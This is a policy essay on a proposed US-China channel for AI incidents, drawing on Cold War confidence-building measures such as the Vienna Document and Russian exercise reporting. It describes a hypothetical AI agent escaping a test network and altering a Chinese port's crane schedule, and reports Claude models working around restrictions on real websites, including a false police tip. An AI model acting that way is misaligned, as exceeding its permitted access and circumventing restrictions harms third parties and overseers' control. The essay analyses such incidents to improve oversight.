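
On 25 September, the last day of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House stated that the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published the matching commitment a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both texts. The American text uses the term "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI", and they differ slightly on the date of the next dialogue, which is "by November 2026" in the American version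 and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

This is much less than the superpowers agreed in 1971. The two governments agreed to set up a channel, but neither promised to report anything, and they did not define an incident, name an office or set a deadline. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The governments have not explained which channel an official should use if an AI incident involves the armed forces.

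Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described what amounted to a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

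It is doubtful whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On the day of Bessent's speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that "we don't have anything to announce", as IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI themselves:

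- The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for more communication on AI's safety risks and for human control.
- Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
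- Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

None of these accounts mentions the incident channel. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had happened or that the channel was open. The White House could argue that the technical conversations satisfied its own wording, since they took place "by" November. The presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

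### What analysts in the two countries want from it

Lonergan argues that people should judge the channel as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control, since it would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. Lonergan thinks both governments have reason to want it. They are competing hard over AI, but they also worry about its effect on decisions about nuclear weapons. A Chinese position paper warned as early as 2021 that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

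Lonergan also mentions that China's government considers AI a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, a difference that could cause trouble for drafters. An American official would probably not think to report a flood of forged political videos to Beijing, but a Chinese official might think to report one to Washington.

The most detailed designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with four jobs:

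1. agreeing on definitions of AI risks and incidents
2. routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A small co-ordinating group would direct subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and the two governments would introduce the channel in phases. An official handling an emergency has no time to find out why it happened, so an AI channel also needs an equivalent of the yearly naval meetings held under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which reviewed past incidents well.

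Godek and Elmgren take their format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea and in the air since 1998. They present it as evidence that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. However, China cancelled these meetings in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The precedent suggests that such a dialogue can restart after a political crisis but may be unavailable during one.

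*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier IAPS proposal by Karson and Koh, focuses on the line itself and explains why the existing ones are inadequate. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and the people who answer it lack the expertise to judge a technical report about AI. Calls on the older Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

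They therefore want a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, because they expect political shocks to disrupt it less than a military one. The State Department could lead on the American side because it already runs a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could provide technical support. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which has technical staff. Pairing diplomats with specialists on both sides would avoid the mismatch of the 2024 Geneva talks.

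In practice the trade negotiators have taken charge. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was a practical choice because the trade teams meet often and have a fairly stable relationship. That is a good reason for them to negotiate the channel, but not to operate it. A finance ministry has no one on duty overnight who can read server logs, and a negotiator who learns of an embarrassing accident may be tempted to use it in the next round of tariff talks.

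Chinese commentators have asked for a stricter arrangement than IAPS did. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in October that the channel must not remain a verbal promise. It called for agreement on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen if a government fails to report. The table compares the two positions with what the governments have announced.

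| Question | Karson and Koh | 玉渊谭天 | Announced so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | AI endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response | Serious loss of control or escape by a model, on an agreed scale | Undefined |
| How fast? | Faster than existing lines, with no figure | To be agreed | Not stated |
| Is reporting a duty? | No, it is voluntary | Yes, with consequences for failing to report | Not stated |
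| Who runs it? | Civilian agencies with technical support | Not stated | Not stated |

A penalty for failing to report would be hard to apply, because the accuser would have to prove that the other government knew about the incident. A duty to answer questions is much easier to check, since the government that asked knows whether it got a reply. A compromise between voluntary and mandatory reporting could let governments decide whether to report their own incidents but commit them to answering questions within a fixed time.

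Another Chinese expert, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a sweeping framework for co-operation unrealistic but still favours communication about incidents, because a rival could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Abiri objects in Caixin that a report comes only after something has gone wrong, and wants the two governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. But according to the commentary from 玉渊谭天, without reports nobody accumulates the cases that show how the risks are changing. That is a reason to begin with reports, and the same cases would also improve rules for testing before release.

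### An intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can break into a practice network. Because of a configuration error, the agent gets onto the internet. It enters a server belonging to a port operator in Ningbo, China, copies some passwords and alters the crane schedule.

| Hour | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody notices | The agent enters the server while the test runs unattended |
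| 5 | Engineers find the altered schedule and trace the connection to a data centre in Virginia | |
| 6 | The port informs the authorities | |
| 8 | Beijing's duty officer asks Washington whether it knows anything | |
| 9 | | Washington's duty officer confirms receipt, knows nothing yet, and starts asking companies |
| 14 | | The developer finds the agent in its logs and stops it |
| 16 | Beijing receives a first report and passes it to the port | Washington sends the report |

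The victim's government makes the first call, to ask a question. A channel only for notification would have carried nothing until hour 16, and Beijing would have spent eight hours wondering whether it was under attack. The Vienna Document's provision for requests is therefore at least as important here as its provision for reports. If Beijing had requested a call over the Defense Telephone Link at hour 8, the call could not have taken place until hour 56.

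Under Karson and Koh's definition, this intrusion might not count as an incident, since a muddled crane schedule hardly demands a large-scale response. Yet Beijing could easily mistake it for preparation for sabotage. The definition should therefore also include any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into another country's government systems or critical infrastructure, however little damage it does. But covering every computer in the country would overwhelm duty officers with reports of ordinary attacks.

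Karson and Koh would also keep clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to the other state out of the channel. That is sensible once the facts are known, but at hour 8 neither government knows whether this is such an incident. The two sides should borrow the 1971 wording and open the channel to unexplained incidents. If the intrusion turns out to be espionage, they can discuss it through a different channel.

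The deadlines might look like this, as a starting point for negotiation:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Developer tells its own government | 4 hours after it has good reason to suspect an intrusion abroad |
| That government tells the other | 2 hours later |
| A government confirms receipt of a question | 1 hour |
| It gives a first answer, however incomplete | 12 hours after the question |
| It sends updates | Every 24 hours until both sides consider the incident over |
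| The two governments review the incident | Within 60 days |

In the example, Beijing asks at hour 8, so the first answer is due by hour 20. It arrives at hour 16. A limit shorter than 12 hours would encourage officials to guess, while a much longer one would leave the Chinese government to decide on its response without hearing from Washington.

The first report should be short and should separate what the sender knows from what it doesn't. In this case it could read:

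- **What happened:** An AI agent operated by an American company entered the server you identified. The company was testing it and did not intend this.
- **Government involvement:** None that we know of.
- **Present state:** The company stopped the agent at hour 14. It is checking for copies running elsewhere.
- **What you should do:** Change the 41 passwords listed below, and check three further addresses that the agent contacted.
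- **What we don't know:** Whether it entered other systems in China.
- **Next report:** Within 24 hours, from the same duty officer.

The report leaves out the name of the model, its test results and its design, none of which the port needs. The hardest item to leave out is the flaw the agent used to get in. If the flaw is in software that thousands of organisations run and nobody else knows about it, describing it would give Beijing a way to attack the others. Washington could tell the software's maker about the flaw at the same time and give the port a temporary protection, such as switching off one function.

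Beijing cannot verify the report's statement about government involvement, and an intelligence service could use "our agent escaped" as a cover story. But the engineers can check other parts of the report, such as whether the passwords match those the agent used and whether the intrusions stop at hour 14. A rival may well believe one such explanation, but if a country's agents keep escaping into foreign defence ministries, the rival will suspect that the intrusions are deliberate.

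Suppose an agent running on a Chinese model breaks into an American hospital's computers. Anyone can download most Chinese models, so the person running the agent might be a criminal in a third country, and Beijing might not know about the break-in. The duty to report should therefore fall on the country where the operator is, not the one where the model was made. Beijing could still help by asking the developer about the model's weaknesses.

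### Incidents that nobody has noticed

The timetable assumes that somebody notices the intrusion. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

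In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune (2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact of the unintended actions to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

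The American government could not have reported the incident during those two months, because neither the developer nor, it seems, the police had recognised what it was. Even if the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry and the two governments had had a fully staffed channel, no report would have been sent. A four-hour deadline would have made no difference, because it would have started only once someone recognised the incident.

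The same weakness runs through the domestic rules on which a channel would depend.

| Rule | What the organisation must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
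| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may choose to sign | Serious incidents | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm |
| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, 2025 | Serious cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI is involved | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

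China's rules require by far the fastest reporting, which is why the port in the example reports within an hour. But they were written for organisations whose own networks have been attacked or have failed. A Chinese developer whose agent has strayed into someone else's network may not think it has had a cybersecurity incident.

California's definition of a reportable incident is a bigger problem. It covers catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. A harmless intrusion into a foreign port would probably fall outside it, so the company might not have to tell the state. Even if the definition did apply, a developer that took two months to discover an incident could lawfully wait another 15 days to report it. Washington might then learn of it about 75 days after it happened, and only if California passed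 the report on.

Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that waiting for it to mature would take too long. They are probably right, because negotiating the channel will take months, and the governments can improve their own rules meanwhile. Both show signs of wanting to do so. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of the danger of "technological loss of control". Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model seems to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight of frontier models.

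The most useful improvement would be a law requiring developers to record every outside system that their agents contact during tests and internal work, and to review those records within, say, three days. Software could do most of the reviewing. The governments could then count the four hours from when the developer discovered the intrusion, or should have discovered it from its records. Developers would still miss some incidents, but they could no longer gain time by not checking.

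### Reports as intelligence and as propaganda

A government that reports an accident tells its rival that its controls failed, and often how. The rival may also learn what an unreleased model can do, or how long a company takes to notice trouble. Governments have good reason to fear this. Chow (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post article *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials recommend US-China AI talks partly because they offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument is effective in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to say as little as possible.

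Karson and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts about incidents and exclude intelligence exchange and disputes over blame. This limit is particularly helpful when an incident has crossed the border. In the Ningbo case, the Chinese engineers already had the server's logs and knew what the agent had done. Washington's report mainly added the cause and which passwords to change, which gave Beijing little it could use against the United States.

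The limit works less well for an incident inside one country, such as a criminal group's theft of a model's files. The other government would want to know, because the thieves might use the model against it, but it would have no evidence of its own. A report would reveal both the theft and the company's poor security. A first agreement might make reporting such thefts voluntary and require answers only about incidents with effects in the other country.

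Propaganda is the more immediate worry for Beijing. When Bessent praised the Shenzhen agreement on human control in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official deciding whether to report an escaped agent has to expect American officials to cite the report in similar remarks or use it to argue for tighter chip controls. American officials have the same problem, since Chinese state media could present each American report as proof that US companies are reckless.

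The two sides could agree to keep reports confidential, as the American and Soviet navies mostly did with their yearly reviews. If one side published a report anyway, the other would be free to release the full exchange. Neither promise would hold in a serious quarrel, but a government that leaked a report would probably receive no more of them. Silence also harms a government when the victim already has evidence, as Moscow found in 1986, because the victim's account becomes the only one.

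American officials also fear that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has done with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it. That is partly right, but a government that needs a channel can still refuse to answer for a week to make a point. Regular use should make that less likely. If technical staff exchange a test message every week and discuss one minor incident a month, refusing to answer becomes a visible decision that a senior official has to make, and staff on both sides will at least know who their counterparts are.

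## Judging whether the measures work, and how they fail

The CSCE states adopted their measures to make war by mistake less likely, but nobody can count how many wars they prevented. Officials judging these measures must therefore rely on indirect signs, any of which can mislead.

| Sign | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Notices on time, observers invited, inspections accepted | A weak rule is easy to obey |
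| Fewer false alarms | Alarms that a notice or an answer brought to an end | Governments keep most alarms secret |
| Earlier warning | Time between a breach and an attack | Ministers may ignore the breach |
| Less intimidation | Exercises near a neighbour during a political dispute | An announced exercise can still frighten people |

Compliance is the easiest thing to measure, but a government can comply for show. According to a State Department cable on Unredacted, the Soviet party congress of February 1976 apparently endorsed a policy of emphasising how well Moscow kept the new rules. That October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, twice suggested that the measures were desirable and effective. Five years later his army was threatening Poland, apparently without violating the measures.

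### Poland, 1980 and 1981

After Polish workers formed the independent trade union Solidarity in 1980, the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia pressed the Polish government to suppress it. NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981), a confidential review of October 1980 to May 1981, describes "extensive military preparations and manoeuvres in and around Poland". No Warsaw Pact country gave notice of any of them, but NATO's political committee concluded that the available evidence "does not indicate that these would have had to be notified".

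The committee also saw no sign of "major" manoeuvres in Eastern Europe. This is consistent with its description, because only manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops counted as major. NATO had good reason to look for a breach, so its failure to find one is fairly convincing evidence of compliance. The same review accused the three governments of implicitly violating the Act's principles on the threat of force, non-intervention and self-determination. This suggests that the notification rule was too weak, and that the Soviet Union could obey it while violating principles in the same document.

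This was a serious failure by the measures' own standard. Lachowski cites the Norwegian defence expert Johan Jørgen Holst's view that the first CBMs were meant to "inhibit the political exploitation of military force", and that preventing surprise attack became the main aim only later. Lachowski and Rotfeld's *Success or Failure* (2002) puts the effect of the 1975 measures on Soviet conduct near Poland at "almost nil".

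A lower threshold might not have helped much. Kosaka argues that a duty to give notice makes an immediate show of force harder, because Moscow would have to wait three weeks. That could matter in a sudden crisis, but the Polish crisis lasted more than a year. A government that wants to frighten its neighbour may also be glad to announce an exercise in advance, and Darilek accepts that openness can magnify coercion. To reduce intimidation, a rule has to restrict the exercise itself. The Stockholm Document's limits did this for large planned exercises, but a state could still hold an alert of any size during a crisis.

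### Zapad-81

The Soviet notice of the Zapad-81 exercise of September 1981 had a different problem, because it left out the number of troops and the types of unit. The November 1981 edition of NATO's *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* records that the notice came on 14 August, exactly 21 days before the exercise began, though some accounts describe the exercise as unannounced. The notice named the Baltic Sea and the Byelorussian and Baltic military districts. Western diplomats asked the foreign and defence ministries in Moscow for the missing details but did not get them.

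The Final Act required those details for a major manoeuvre within its area. If Moscow believed, as it told Washington, that the exercise lay outside the frontier strip, it may have regarded even this bare notice as a courtesy. The United States disagreed, and President Reagan told Congress on 23 January 1984 that the Soviet Union had violated its political commitment by giving inadequate notice (Reagan Library, 1984).

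Reagan's message covered seven disputes over Soviet compliance. It qualified four findings with words such as "probable" or "almost certainly", but not the one on Zapad-81. Anyone could check the notice by reading it, whereas a charge about the size of a nuclear test depended on uncertain measurements. The timing also helped, because NATO presented its own proposals at Stockholm the next day. Those proposals led to the detailed form that made such an omission much harder to excuse.

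### When fighting starts

Compliance with the Stockholm rules was good, and Lachowski and Rotfeld report no major infringements before the end of the Cold War. But relations were improving throughout those years, and no participating state was preparing to attack another. Lachowski and Rotfeld also describe the first hard tests of the rules, which came in the wars that followed.

| Case | What happened | The reason given |
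|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, 1991 | Austria and Hungary invoked the procedure on unusual military activity, and Hungary protested after Yugoslav aircraft bombed one of its towns. Neither step had any result | Other states took no follow-up action |
| Chechnya, 1994–95 | Russia gave no notice of its troop concentration | The war was a domestic matter, and the press was covering it |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Russian inspectors could not see all NATO forces in Macedonia and Albania | Safety and the protection of troops |
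| Chechnya, 1999–2000 | Russia reported troop numbers but at first admitted no observers | It was fighting "bandits and terrorists" |
| Uzbekistan, 2000 | The government turned down two American inspections | Lack of money, technical problems and a recent Italian visit |

The Kosovo case shows that a Western government could also put secrecy first. American commanders feared that Russian inspectors would pass what they saw to Belgrade, which NATO was bombing. The fear was reasonable, but Germany and Britain let their own officers in Macedonia brief the Russians, so the secrecy probably went further than necessary. Russia was somewhat more open in its second Chechen war than in its first. It admitted a German team to areas next to Chechnya in February 2000 and a multinational group to the combat zone in June.

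Lachowski and Rotfeld call confidence a "fair-weather" feature that can hardly exist in a crisis. The measures were designed for two blocs at peace, and an army at war has strong reasons to hide its positions. A drafter should therefore expect an AI agreement to provide less information in a crisis and not rely on it as the only source of information.

### Exercises of 12,700 troops

Under the Vienna Document, states must give notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers to those with at least 13,000. NATO (2017) published the troop numbers Russia had announced for its yearly strategic exercises alongside estimates of how many actually took part. These are the exercises for which the table gives both figures, except one in 2011, where the two figures match.

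| Exercise | Announced troops | Estimated troops |
|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2008 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad 2009 | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| Zapad 2013 | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

All the announced figures for Zapad and Kavkaz, in western and southern Russia, were below the threshold at which Russia had to invite observers, and the 2008 figure was also below the threshold for giving notice. Russia announced about 100,000 troops for Vostok, in its far east, where the Vienna Document does not apply. It announced almost as many for Tsentr, in a military district that lies largely beyond the Urals. This contrast is better evidence of evasion than the estimates, which come from Russia's main rival.

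Russia could have produced these gaps without lying. According to Alexander Graef's commentary *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (European Leadership Network, 2025), Russia broke large exercises into smaller ones because the thresholds apply only to troops under a single command. If so, 12,700 may have been an accurate figure for one part of Zapad 2017, even though neighbours had to worry about the whole exercise.

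Russia also relied heavily on surprise readiness checks, which count as alerts. NATO cites reports that some involved about 150,000 troops. Graef adds that Russia often uses such checks as cover for moving units into position for Zapad over the summer. The exemption for alerts thus hides the build-up, the phase that a neighbour most needs to know about. Litzenberger (2017), in *Beyond Zapad 2017*, regards the whole pattern as an effort to dodge Russia's commitments, which is the most plausible explanation.

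### February 2022 and afterwards

On 11 February 2022, with Russian forces gathered around its borders, Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure on unusual military activity to ask Moscow for an explanation. Russia had 48 hours to reply and did not. Other Russian troops were in Belarus for a joint exercise due to end on 20 February. That day Belarus announced that the exercise would continue, and four days later Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory.

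The missed deadline gave eleven days' warning. It added little for the United States, whose intelligence agencies had been warning of an invasion for months, but any participating state could understand it without satellites of its own. Many European governments still doubted that Russia would attack. The procedure worked as a warning, but it was of limited use because governments had not agreed what they would do if Russia did not respond.

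Graef's commentary describes a complete halt after this, with Russia ending the annual data exchange, inspections and evaluation visits. Kosaka dates the suspension of the data exchange to 2023, perhaps because the formal step came later than the change in practice. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did no better. Russia left it on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members suspended it the same day, according to Zagorski (2024). Many other states still apply the Vienna Document among themselves, so Zagorski's description of it as "not operational" amid the war is too sweeping, but those states have the least to fear from each other.

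Belarus is an unusual case. It told all participating states about Zapad 2025, invited observers, and kept asking to inspect sites in NATO countries. It also proposed a regional agreement that would let neighbours inspect areas within 80 kilometres of either side of their borders. But Lithuanian intelligence expected only 8,000 of up to 30,000 troops to exercise in Belarus, so nearly three quarters of the troops would be where no one was applying the rules. Belarus also depends heavily on Moscow, so its neighbours have reason to suspect that it is being open on Russia's behalf.

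Graef (2025) argues in *From crisis to strategy* that the future relevance of the OSCE's measures depends on an end to the war, after which the organisation could support ceasefire monitoring and reconsider its rules on exercises. Kosaka, writing in April 2026, does not mention Russia returning to the data exchange.

### A crisis game and other tests

For *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis*, Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues (1987) ran two political-military games at RAND in the spring of 1986, a few months before the Stockholm Document was adopted. Players handled a US-Soviet crisis with possible European CSBMs in force. The games tested whether the measures would help players make crucial distinctions and decisions, make no difference, or do more harm than good.

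The two games produced no evidence that the measures reduced miscalculation or misunderstanding, or that they made misunderstandings worse. The players concentrated on their own beliefs and ignored evidence about the other side's intentions. Two games are far too few to prove that CSBMs have no effect, and they could not test what years of routine notices might do to officials' expectations before a crisis. But the players' behaviour is a reason not to assume that better information leads to better decisions.

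Historical research suggests that the measures influenced governments in a different way, by acting as what Hughes (2021) calls a "tripwire". *Undermining a measure of confidence* examines NATO's reactions to Soviet and Russian exercises from 1980 to 2017. The size and make-up of an exercise rarely changed how threatened the alliance felt, but breaches of the rules did, because NATO took them as a sign that Moscow did not intend to be bound by rules at all.

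A rule can therefore create a grievance as well as prevent one. In *Rough communication*, a book chapter published in 2026, Hughes adds that NATO complained less about losing warning than about Russia's disregard for the measures, and that the missing notices did not leave NATO ignorant of Russian capabilities. NATO could already see most of what a notice would have contained, so the important thing was Russia's willingness to send one. With AI, governments can see far less from outside, so the contents of a notice would matter more.

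Hughes also finds that Russia judged NATO's exercises mainly by the strength they displayed and how close they came to its territory. Even small exercises near its borders worried Moscow, especially if many allies took part. NATO could therefore follow every rule and still not reassure Russia. Similarly, a powerful new American AI model might worry Beijing even if the United States gave complete notice of it.

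Evidence on false alarms is thin. Drawing on archives and interviews, Heuser argues in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings* that exercises by both sides did the most to damage relations in the early 1980s. If Heuser is right, the Final Act's measures, in force since 1975, did not prevent exercises from causing alarm, though they did not cover some of the most frightening activities, including Able Archer. Governments did not publish a list of alarms that a notice had calmed, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The United States and China could easily start such a record for their AI channel by logging each question and whether the answer settled the matter.

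In *Effectiveness of the Vienna Document CSBM Regime*, Prezelj and Harangozo (2014) assessed experts' perceptions of how well the rules work. According to an OSCE press release, Prezelj told a meeting in Vienna in April 2018 that the document had been "surprisingly effective" in the past but faced serious challenges. Expert opinion is useful for learning which procedures work in practice, but it is weaker evidence that the measures prevented crises, because experts cannot observe what would have happened without them.

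### Cause or symptom

Sceptics argue that such measures succeed only when relations are already improving. Darilek links each success to a political opening: the hotline to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, the Final Act to the détente of the early 1970s, and the later agreements to Gorbachev. He argues that the negotiations did not themselves produce fundamental political change, and that the revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe did far more to bring about the force cuts of 1990. Lachowski also credits political change for those cuts, though the measures may have been a catalyst.

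Kosaka makes the opposite case. The prospect of a conference on military measures helped keep the Madrid meeting going after Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981. Delegates agreed on the conference's terms days after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. By the end of that year all other East-West arms talks had stopped, but both superpowers sent their foreign ministers to the opening of the conference in Stockholm. The two ministers held a separate meeting there, and the Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled them "trying to find their way out of the dangerous impasse".

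The dates support part of each argument. Stockholm shows that rivals can start and sustain talks when relations are very bad. But Moscow did not accept inspection until seventeen months after Gorbachev took power, so strict rules had to wait until relations improved. Kosaka's larger claim, that the process helped end the Cold War, is harder to establish because it relies on the order of events and on participants' memoirs.

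A thaw in relations was not enough either. The separate talks on force cuts in Vienna continued into the Gorbachev years without producing an agreement. At Stockholm, by contrast, the delegates already had agreed terms, draft measures and a closing date when Soviet policy changed. That preparation is the best practical argument for negotiating while relations are bad.

Darilek's position is closer to this than it first appears. Starting and sustaining such talks seems to take only "a modicum of political will", and Darilek thinks they have the best chance when relations are just beginning to improve, since measures can seem less relevant once relations have been transformed. Lachowski and Rotfeld list six conditions that helped in Europe. Two of them, a shared fear of an unintended war and a standing forum for negotiation, do not require friendship. Others, such as the small number of main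 players and a fairly stable balance between them, were features of the Cold War that negotiators could not have created.

### False confidence and the attacker's double bind

A notice can also reassure a government that ought to be worried, as critics of the first measures feared. Darilek's answer is to combine notices with observers, inspections and limits on exercises, which puts an attacker in a "double bind". If it complies, it must announce its preparations, let foreigners watch and perhaps hold back forces, which weakens the attack and may expose it. If it refuses, it loses surprise because the refusal warns other governments. Outright limits make this more effective because a breach is easier to recognise.

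Some critics thought an attacker could prepare within the rules, sit through several inspections and still achieve surprise. Others thought this possible but too risky. The Stockholm Document also had loopholes, since alerts needed no advance notice and a state could turn away inspectors once it had accepted its quota of inspections. NATO proposed stricter measures in the talks on conventional forces. They would have required 42 days' notice before a state called up 40,000 or more reservists, put many tanks and guns in monitored storage, and allowed exercises with more than 40,000 troops only once every two years. The negotiators dropped these measures from the treaty of 1990, partly because they ran out of time and partly because the Soviet threat was fading.

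The argument also assumes that the defender will act on the warning. In the RAND study, which Darilek co-wrote, the players ignored evidence about the other side's intentions. The argument further assumes that the attacker needs surprise, but in 2022 Russia refused to explain itself, gave up most of its surprise, and invaded Ukraine anyway. Graef's 2025 commentary sensibly concludes that governments should treat non-compliance as a signal of intent and attach clear consequences to it, which they often failed to do.

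### An attack without massing

The double bind works because an army has to bring troops, fuel and ammunition together before it can invade, and the rules cover that step. Whether it works for AI depends on what an attacker would have to assemble.

| AI activity | What the attacker must assemble | Does complying get in the way? | Does refusing give a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending autonomous drones to a border | Vehicles, crews and supplies | Yes, much as with tanks | Yes |
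| Building a large data centre | Land, power, cooling and chips | Somewhat, because rivals learn its size | Yes, but of capacity, not intent |
| Secretly training a much stronger model | Several weeks on chips already installed | Yes, if inspectors can check computing records | Only if trade secrets are already off limits |
| Using an existing model for a cyberattack | Almost nothing new | No | No, because no rule requires a notice |

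Darilek's reply holds well for drones and partly for data centres and training, but it fails for the cyberattack. A government could announce every training run truthfully, admit every inspector and then use a model it had properly declared to attack a rival's power grid. Complying would not have delayed the attack. The rival might even be less prepared than before, if years of accurate notices had led it to spend less on defending its networks.

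Requiring notice of offensive cyber operations would not close this gap, because no government would announce one. The remaining protection is to make such an attack less likely to succeed, through better-defended networks and prompt answers when a rival's agent is found in them. An AI notice should also state what it does not cover, so ministers don't mistake a declaration about training for a promise about use.

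False confidence about AI can also arise when nobody is planning an attack. A Soviet general who announced 14,000 troops knew roughly how many he had. But a developer may honestly report that a model is safe and be wrong, because the model behaved differently during testing or because nobody noticed what its agents were doing. The double bind does not help here, because the developer is not trying to deceive anyone. A government that receives such a notice should ask how the developer reached its conclusion and what evidence would have changed it.
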